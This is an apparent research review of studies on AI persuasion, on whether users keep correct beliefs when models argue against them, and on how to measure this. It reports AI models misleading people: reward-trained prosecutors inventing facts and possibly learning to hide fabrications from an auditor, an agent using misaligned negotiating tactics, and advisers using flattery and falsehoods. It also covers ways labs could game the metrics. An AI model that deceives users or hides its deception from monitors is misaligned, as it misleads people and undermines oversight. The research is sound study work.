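These results all depend on the auditor. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed its verdicts on 30 arguments and agreed with 95% of them, though seeing the verdicts first may have influenced them. The auditor was also the same language model as the juror, and a prosecutor trained against it might learn to hide its fabrications rather than stop fabricating. The results were similar when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the juror. The penalties also reduced misaligned tactics in two tasks that the prosecutor had not trained on, persuading someone to view a house and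 giving nutrition advice.

### What do the experiments show about commercial models?

Makers of commercial chatbots don't say they train models to persuade, and these experiments can't show whether they do. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o comes closest to showing it, because it measured the effect of a company's own post-training on real people. OpenAI's update, presumably made for other reasons, increased persuasion more than the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built for that purpose. But they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. They had also told both versions to argue for a position, so someone who asks ChatGPT an ordinary question may see a much smaller difference in accuracy, or none.

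Selecting replies with a reward model also helped commercial models less, raising their persuasion by only 0.6 points on average, from 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less to gain by choosing among them. A company that trained the model itself could change the replies more.

The sales experiment is more relevant to companies that build on someone else's model. An online shop can record which product descriptions sell, and use them to train a model that writes new ones. El and Zou tried this with GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own training service. The trained model's pitches won 58% of simulated sales against the original model's, but El and Zou did not report whether the pitches became less accurate. The service rejected the training job for campaign statements as unsafe and accepted the ones for sales and social media.

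The courtroom experiment is most relevant to AI agents that negotiate for someone, because developers are likely to reward these agents for the outcome. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. A developer could apply the penalty to a sales agent fairly easily by comparing its statements with a product catalogue, but this would be much harder with a general chatbot, which has no fixed list of permitted facts.

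None of the experiments reproduces the mix of rewards that a large company uses. That mix normally includes rewards for correct answers, which could make the loss of accuracy smaller. But the experiments' training was also brief. Wei and colleagues needed only 100 steps to produce a prosecutor that invented six facts per trial, and a company with millions of users can train on far more feedback. A company could find out how its own training affects accuracy by repeating the GPT-4o comparison before each release, with ordinary questions as well as political arguments.

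## Can people keep a correct answer when an AI argues against it?

Counting a model's false claims doesn't show what people believed after talking to it. To measure that, researchers need to ask questions with known answers and record what each person thought before and after the conversation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The questions were hard, and people got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

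The adviser was usually an AI model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, told to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed to use false information. It built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

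### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

The third experiment, with 420 university students, most directly tests whether people keep a correct belief. For the fifth question, the researchers picked the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI then argued for the wrong answer in a conversation with some students, while others saw only a one-line hint stating that answer.

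| Form of advice | AI's record on the first four questions | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | All right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback clearly took the AI's record into account. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of students out of an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for a model that had been right four times. With only about 50 students in each group, that difference could be chance, and the record probably had no effect on students who got no feedback.

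Feedback made people warier of a bad adviser, but also more willing to follow a good one on the one occasion when it was wrong. Among students whose AI had been right every time until then, 67% of those who got feedback gave up the right answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Following an adviser that has always been right is usually sensible, but it means an accurate model's rare errors can be unusually convincing.

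Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is mostly lost, not gained. Their fourth experiment gives mixed support. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% in the last, when its record was perfect. This rise could be due to chance, but GPT-5's first arguments were also more often true than its last ones. In a fairer comparison, where half the arguments were true both times, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%.

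### When people were unsure to begin with

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. Confidence averaged just over 20%, and about half the original answers were right. With feedback, the AI got 95% of students to change their answers when its record was perfect, 80% when it was mixed and 61% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

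Unsure people may change their answer even if the advice has no effect. The researchers assumed that someone with confidence c would switch by chance with probability (1 − c) / 2, so a person who was 21% confident would switch about 40% of the time. With the consistently wrong adviser, 61% switched, which is well above that rate. Students with this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most of them still took its advice on the last question.

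Students without feedback noticed some of the AI's errors themselves. In the third experiment, they mostly felt sure of their answers to the first four questions. On those questions, the AI persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. But resisting the AI's false arguments did not make students more sceptical of it later. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

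Feedback doesn't always change people's opinion of an AI either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every answer, they learned whether the AI had been right and used a slider to estimate how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 cases, the estimate did not change. Some of these people may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider, so the figure may overstate how often feedback had no effect.

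Jones and colleagues found that students who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were more accurate at first, but no harder for the AI to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant.

### How much does being right help the persuader?

Jones and colleagues found that how much more persuasive an AI is when it is right depends on how confident the listener is. They combined 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the person and its track record could not reveal whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. They estimate that being right gave the AI an advantage of about 1 percentage point if the listener was 50% confident and 17 points if the listener was 90% confident.

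Confidence helped people keep right answers more than it stopped them from correcting wrong ones. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of overturning a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its chance of correcting a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right may know the reason for their answer and can use it to test the AI's argument. Even so, the AI would overturn most right answers held with 90% confidence. People were also poor judges of when to be confident, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

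Part of truth's advantage came from conversations in which the AI conceded. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. When all conversations with a concession are excluded, truth's average advantage falls just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remains. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but the sourdough question had been dropped from the set by then. When a model never concedes a false point, users lose one of the clearest signs that it is wrong.

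In the fourth experiment, with 386 adults in the United States, some advisers were other participants. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. The human advisers were particularly bad at defending wrong answers. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5.

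If half the people in each group started out right, these figures imply that 66% were right after talking to a human adviser (the average of the 65% corrected and the 67% who kept a right answer) and about 58% after talking to GPT-5. The human advisers were less persuasive but left people better informed, because they corrected fewer mistakes than GPT-5 but caused far fewer new ones. Arguing for the correct answer increased the humans' persuasiveness more than GPT-5's, but that difference could be due to chance. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, so an expert might have been more persuasive when arguing for either right or wrong answers.

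Another option is to let people hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

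The debate group's improvement may not be due to the debates. The group started below 50%, so random guessing alone would have raised its score by almost nine points. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be chance if, as the percentages suggest, about 90 people judged debates and 80 questioned the single adviser. The single adviser's result does agree with the other experiments, since an AI that is wrong half the time can undo as many right answers as it corrects.

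### A quiz with money at stake

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and didn't pay them for right answers. People who are paid for right answers might think harder. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-question quiz in which participants earned money for right answers. The quiz included trivia, questions about common illusions and forecasts of future events. Some participants took it alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

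In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was the persuader, and questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

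Claude helped people more than the paid humans did when it argued for the right answer, and harmed them more when it argued for the wrong one. People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, though some of them would have got the question wrong anyway. Paying people for right answers therefore didn't always stop them from being misled, but they gave way less often than the students had.

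The study compares groups and did not record each person's answer before the chat, so the share of correct answers lost has to be estimated. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points. Since 70.2% of answers would otherwise have been correct, people lost at least 22% of their correct answers. The same calculation gives 23% for DeepSeek. The true losses may be higher, because some people might have switched from a wrong answer to a correct one, which would offset part of the loss.

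The AIs became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave it 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and its lead shrank by about 0.8 points per question, so it would have disappeared by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. Claude's success on those questions fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the quiz, while its success with true arguments did not clearly change.

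This is more encouraging than the finding that students without feedback never became more sceptical. Participants in the quiz already knew more of the answers, which would have made false arguments easier to recognise, and they had ten questions instead of five in which to notice a pattern. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned to discount the AI, but people who resist once may also be more sceptical in general. Both AIs also repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices more than the humans did, which could have contributed.

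Neither study retested people days or weeks later. A person who gave up a right answer might return to it after looking it up, or might forget the AI's argument and remember only its wrong conclusion. Some of GPT-4o's influence in the political conversations lasted at least a month, but a changed opinion on policy may last for a longer or shorter time than a changed answer to a physics question.

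### Detail, confidence and flattery

In the third student experiment, one-line hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%, so the AI's explanation mattered as well as its answer. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested which features of an explanation affect beliefs in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They asked 304 US adults to rate factual claims from certainly false to certainly true, and opinions from complete disagreement to complete agreement, before and after reading an AI's answer.

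The researchers wrote six versions of each answer. A brief version gave one source and one fact, and a detailed one gave at least two of each, with statistics. Both came in three tones. The unsure tone used phrases like "I'm not sure", the plain tone stated the facts, and the emphatic tone added words like "undoubtedly".

They measured belief switches and belief shifts. A switch is a change of side, such as from thinking a claim false to thinking it true. A shift is how far someone's rating moves towards the AI's position. Someone who moves from 20% to 40% sure of a claim the AI supports has shifted by 20 points without switching.

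Detailed answers caused more of both, adding about 4 points to the average shift. The plain tone was the most persuasive, with an average shift of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for the emphatic tone and 10.6 for the unsure one. Only the plain tone produced clearly more switches than the unsure one. People whose first opinion was weak shifted more, as in the other experiments.

This seems to conflict with the quiz, where Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" could account for about a fifth of Claude's advantage over humans. But they only counted words, which may have appeared alongside other features of Claude's writing. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about tone because they randomly varied the tone of the same answer. Their results indicate that a model gains little influence by insisting that it is right, but loses influence by admitting doubt.

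The AI was always right about the factual claims, so this experiment can't show how often detail or confidence leads people to abandon a correct belief. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so people still gave the wrong answer a fifth of the time with the correct information in front of them. In about 10% of all cases, they misread which side the AI supported.

Flattery may also help a false argument. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in their conversations. When they controlled for the other tactics, only flattery and misleading statements were linked to success. The odds of success were 1.83 times as high when the AI used flattery, which is equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 65%. The link could also arise because an adviser flatters people who have already started to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and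 controlled for what the person had written before it, and the link was even stronger.

This is still a correlation, and it differs from the earlier experiment, where flattery was the worst predictor of whether people's choices converged. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

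### Medical advice

An AI can fail its users without arguing for anything false. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache in a 20-year-old student. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

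When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

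The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full description | 94.9% |
| The model mentions it in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant names it in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The second loss happened because people didn't know which suggestion to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from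 the model's suggestions at random.

A test of the model alone doesn't measure whether patients forget to mention symptoms or ignore good advice, because the examiner supplies every relevant symptom and marks the model's answer directly. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

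When language models replaced the human participants as patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about the simulated-user experiments described earlier, although the simulated customers in the sales experiment did agree closely with real ones.

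The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The researchers also didn't ask for a diagnosis before the conversation, so the results can't show how many chatbot users had the right idea at first and dropped it, and how many never had it.

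## How can a metric show whether a user's correct belief survives a conversation?

Researchers must ask for an answer both before and after the conversation to measure how many people abandon a correct belief. In a full test, each participant answers a question and rates their confidence, discusses the question with the model, then answers and rates their confidence again. The researchers mark both answers against a key. A comparison group answers twice without using the AI.

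Marking the first answers shows the user's ground truth, which is what each person correctly believed at the start. Two rates then describe what the conversation did:

retention rate = users right before and after / all users right before

correction rate = users wrong before but right after / all users wrong before.

Neither name is a standard term, though researchers use similar measures under other names.

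Suppose two more imaginary models, C and D, each talk to 100 users, and 60 users in each group start with the right answer.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Started right and stayed right | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Started wrong and ended right | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Right at the end | 64 | 64 |
| Retention rate | 90% | 97% |
| Correction rate | 25% | 15% |

C talked six people out of a right answer and D only two, but C also corrected four more people than D did. A company that measured only final accuracy would therefore consider the models equally good.

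Which model is better depends on who uses it, because

final accuracy = share right before × retention rate + share wrong before × correction rate.

If the two rates stayed the same in other groups, C would be better wherever fewer than 60% of users start out right. In a group where 30% know the answer, C would raise accuracy to about 45% and D to about 40%. Among nurses, if 80% already knew the answer, C would lower accuracy to 77%, while D would leave it at about 80%. In practice the rates would change too, because people are more likely to keep a right answer when they are sure of it.

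### Why retention is not enough

A model gets a perfect retention rate if it outputs nothing or confirms whatever the user already believes. The table is based on the assumption that users change their answers only because of the model.

| What the model does | Retention | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Always agrees with the user | 100% | 0% |
| Convinces everyone of one of two answers, picked at random | 50% | 50% |
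| Convinces everyone of the right answer | 100% | 100% |

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when training rewards only resistance to persuasion. Its test, DuET-PD, measures the same pair of rates in AI models as the targets of persuasion. A model first answers a multiple-choice question about general knowledge or safety. It then receives three messages arguing for a wrong answer if it was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false arguments, and another to resist false arguments and accept true ones.

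| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Retention, safety | Correction, safety | Retention, knowledge | Correction, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 72% | 3% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 99% | 1% | 93% | 14% |
| Trained to do both | 86% | 70% | 26% | 89% |

A benchmark that reported only retention would rank the second version first, even though that version had almost stopped accepting corrections about safety. The version trained on both kinds of argument did much better on the safety questions, but it still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers on the knowledge questions.

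Retention, the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps, is easy to confuse with final accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right at the end. The DuET-PD paper states that GPT-4o kept its correct position in only 27% of cases when misled on the knowledge questions, but that figure is its final accuracy. GPT-4o first answered 56% of the questions correctly and then abandoned 51% of those answers, so its retention rate was about 49%.

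### Measures that count only disagreements

The closest published measures for human users are relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep a right answer when the AI recommends a wrong one. Relative AI reliance is the share who give up a wrong answer when the AI recommends the right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, and about half of those experiments use these measures.

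Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the final answer in such a case can't show whether the user relied on the AI.

This restriction can make a large difference. Suppose that model C agreed with 50 of the 60 people who started out right and contradicted the other ten, of whom six gave in. Its retention rate is 90%, but relative self-reliance is only 40%. The two figures answer different questions, because the retention rate also depends on how often the model is wrong:

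share of right answers lost = share the model contradicts × share of those users who give in.

For model C, that is 10/60 × 6/10, or 10%. A developer could halve the loss by making the model wrong half as often or its errors half as convincing. Publishing both fractions would show which had happened.

The equation assumes that nobody drops a right answer the AI agreed with. In a real conversation some people do, because they misunderstand what the AI said. Unlike relative self-reliance, the retention rate includes these losses, so it is the better measure of how users fare overall.

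Most researchers in this field already collect the data for both. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice and another afterwards. Raees and Papangelis also warn against instead asking people how much they trust the AI, because someone may trust a system simply for agreeing with them.

### Lucky guesses and second thoughts

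Some people who start with the right answer have only guessed it. Suppose that 20 of 100 people know the answer to a two-option question and the other 80 guess. About 40 of the guessers will be right, so about 60 people will start out right. If the guessers then guess afresh without talking to an AI, about 40 of those 60 will be right again, which is a retention rate of 67%. About 20 of the 40 who started out wrong will now be right, which is a correction rate of 50%.

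A comparison group shows how many users would have abandoned a correct answer anyway. Researchers can also ask users how confident they are in their first answer, then calculate separately how many of those who were at least 80% sure kept their correct answer, since few of them will have been guessing.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does instead of talking to the AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Google DeepMind in which the comparison group read cards that favoured one side of an issue. This comparison shows what a conversation adds beyond one-sided reading. If the group had done nothing between the two answers, the difference between the groups would also have included the effect of the information itself.

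In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) included a third kind of comparison group. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

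By the end, participants gave much higher probabilities to the right answers, and about 74% of their final answers were correct. Another ten people, who had only the web, served as a comparison group and reached 73%. With so few people, the true figure for that group could easily be eight points higher or lower. Still, there is no sign in this comparison that GPT-4's answers helped, and participants who simply copied them would have done about as well.

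The web searches also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This happened even in the second half of the experiment, when they earned $15 for nearly every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if its conclusion was wrong. Letting users look things up therefore does not reliably restore a belief that the AI has overturned.

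### Measuring confidence

The two rates miss changes in confidence. Someone who goes from 95% sure of the right answer to 55% sure still counts as having kept it. The Brier score would register the change, because it is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability a person gives to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and this person's would rise from 0.0025 to 0.2025. Someone who ended up 95% sure of the wrong answer would score 0.9025.

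A good Brier score requires both knowledge and calibration, meaning that people are right about as often as their confidence implies. To check calibration separately, researchers can subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence. C's users and D's users both end up with 64% of their answers right. If C's users were 90% confident on average and D's were 70% confident, C's would be overconfident by 26 points and D's by 6. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a simpler version, in which people estimate how many questions they got right and the researchers subtract the actual number.

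A calibration score can also reward blind trust. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read arguments for both answers before questioning an AI, while others questioned it straight away. The second group deferred to the AI more and had better Brier scores, because it was right on three questions out of four. The same deference would have given them worse scores with a less accurate AI.

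### Would users notice if the model misled them?

Final accuracy has a similar weakness when models are mostly honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary arrangement called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses which answer to argue for and a judge (the person or model who decides) always believes it. Given the choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems. The judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without checking anything, but would believe the AI just as readily if it started to lie.

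By themselves, the retention and correction rates don't show whether anyone would notice if a model became less honest. If a model is right 95% of the time and everyone believes it, both rates will be about 95%, which correctly describes only how users are doing now.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference, which compares how much a judge believes an AI when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood:

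agent score difference = log p(true answer, when the AI argues for it) − log p(false answer, when the AI argues for it).

Each p is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer after hearing the argument. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or 0.29 using natural logarithms. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. A positive score means the AI is more convincing when it tells the truth. Under OpenTrust, the score is log 1 − log 1, or zero.

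The advisers' success rates in the earlier question-and-answer experiment can substitute for these probabilities. GPT-5's rates (78% with true answers and 63% with false ones) give a score of 0.21, and the human advisers' rates (65% and 33%) give 0.68.

The agent score difference doesn't account for what the judge believed beforehand, so it can't show whether a correct belief survived. A developer would need two tests. In the first, the model behaves normally, and the retention and correction rates show how often users keep correct beliefs and correct wrong ones. In the second, researchers tell the model which answer to defend, and the agent score difference shows how much protection users would have if the model were wrong.

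### Debate and consultation

The agent score difference comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check directly. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI told to defend either the right answer or the wrong one.

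Experiments in 2024 mostly measured how often the judge chose the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultation on nine sets of questions, using language models as judges. The judges were more accurate after debates than after consultations on every set. But the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only 50% of the time. Judges were clearly more accurate after a debate than when answering alone only if the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see.

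Kenton and colleagues then let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only a consultant were as likely to believe a wrong choice as a right one. Judges who heard a debate were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to persuade a judge, either in debates or as a lone consultant. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, answered questions about short stories that it could read only in quotations. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training it as a consultant, with no opponent to point out the weaknesses in its arguments, brought no such improvement.

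Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used their own measure to compare these methods on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o mini acted as the judge, while several stronger models argued for the right answers and for plausible wrong ones. The researchers replaced logarithms, which become infinite when a probability is zero, with a formula that simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the highest possible score is 2.

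| How the judge decides | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | 1.24 |
| Reads an argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Questions a consultant | 0.28–0.37 |
| Reads a debate | 1.37–1.42 |

(A judge who answers alone hears no argument. The score then shows how much an AI would gain by giving the true answer if the judge rewarded whichever answer it already believed.)

Reading a one-sided argument left the score almost unchanged, while questioning a consultant lowered it greatly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction makes the judge easier to manipulate, which would be a problem for chatbots because people use them by asking questions. But a difference in instructions may explain part of the gap. The researchers told the consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The models that wrote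 one-sided arguments had to defend their answer whether or not they believed it, but they weren't explicitly told that their arguments could be incorrect.

The benefit of debate was small. The test used a single judge, a fairly weak language model that could already solve most of the problems alone, and the AI systems lied only because the researchers told them to. The test shows how to use the measure but provides little evidence of how people would respond.

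The evidence that hearing both sides helps people is mixed. Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 participants and GPT-3.5, in which they showed some participants arguments for both answers. The arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Participants who had read them did better on questions where the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the AI, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

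### What would a test cost?

The difference in retention between C and D could be due to chance. It is 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5, based on 60 people in each group who started out right. Researchers would need about 216 people who start out right for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold. If 60% of participants start out right, that means 360 conversations per model, or 720 in all, before adding a comparison group.

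Recchia and colleagues paid £18.16 to each participant who discussed four questions with an AI, or about £4.50 a question. At that rate, paying participants for 720 conversations would cost about £3,300. The freelancers who searched the web earned $17.50 a question, so 720 questions at their rate would cost $12,600. A large AI company could easily afford either amount for every major release.

Errors that a model makes on its own are more expensive to study because they are rare. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and users start out right 60% of the time, it will contradict a correct user in about 6% of conversations. Collecting 200 such cases would take more than 3,300 conversations, which would cost about $58,000 at the freelancers' rate. Researchers can save money by choosing questions they know the model gets wrong, or by telling it to defend wrong answers.

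Asking each person many questions also saves money, but each person's answers then affect one another. In the three-task experiment described earlier, from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy varied between tasks. Randomising the order of the questions would stop this carry-over from favouring particular questions, but it would not make one person's answers independent.

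Replacing people with simulated users would be cheaper still, but simulated patients did far better than real ones in the medical study described earlier. Counting manipulative tactics in the model's messages doesn't work well either, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. Google published some of the results in the model's documentation, so at least one large company already runs experiments of roughly this kind before a release. The results differed by topic and country, so a single score from American students would not be enough.

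### Giving people false advice

Assigning a model false claims to argue saves money, but it requires researchers to mislead people on purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it.

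An approval score would have favoured the misleading conversations. People rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory at 4.1 out of 5 on average and the arguments against one at 3.8. They also found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. They may have given these higher ratings because they liked hearing support for something they already half believed.

Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. This suggests that researchers can undo the harm, at least for a short time. Akbulut and colleagues also had an ethics board chaired by independent academics, and required participants to pass a quiz on the explanation they received at the end.

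If researchers correct people straight away, they can't find out whether the false belief would have lasted. They could use harmless questions, such as how fast a sourdough starter grows, and delay the correction for a week with participants' consent. For questions about health or money, they could correct people at once and test them again later to see whether the correction held.

### Does the test resemble real use?

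People often ask a chatbot a question because they haven't formed an opinion yet. Asking them to answer before the conversation may make them think harder than usual, or make them reluctant to back down. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) considers a first prediction useful because it keeps participants from relying only on the AI and provides a baseline for judging their final decisions. But a test that includes this step may overestimate how well people hold on to correct beliefs in everyday use.

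*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept an AI's advice even when they haven't given a first answer. It compares people who saw the advice with a separate group who answered without it. Suppose 40% of people without the advice disagree with the model's answer, but only 15% of those who saw the advice do. The estimated acceptance rate is (40 − 15) / 40, or 62.5%. This method avoids asking people twice, but it measures only the net change, so if some people moved towards the AI's answer and others moved away, the two would partly cancel out.

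The participants and the questions also matter. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Jones and colleagues note that people and AI systems might be more persuasive when they choose their own position, or when their errors are accidental. A model that makes a mistake by accident may produce different arguments from one instructed to defend it. A good test would therefore include some of the model's own errors, despite the extra cost.

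### How could a lab game the score?

The easiest way to game the metric would be to choose favourable questions. If nearly everyone is sure of the correct answer, even a persuasive model will have a high retention rate. If nobody knows the answer, a model can score well on correction without being tested on whether it overturns correct beliefs. An independent tester could prevent this by keeping the questions secret and reporting results for several levels of starting confidence.

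A lab could also raise its retention score by training its model to be vague. A model that lists arguments for both answers and commits to neither would rarely talk anyone out of a right answer. It would also have a lower correction rate, so the lab would benefit only if it published retention alone. A model trained to argue harder for its answers would correct more people but also overturn more right answers.

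Average scores can also hide a small group of users who do badly. The harm done by the model that learned to mislead only 2% of simulated users would barely affect the average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since even a rare failure can matter. For a chatbot, that would mean reporting retention separately for groups such as older people or users who seem lonely, with enough people in each group to measure it.

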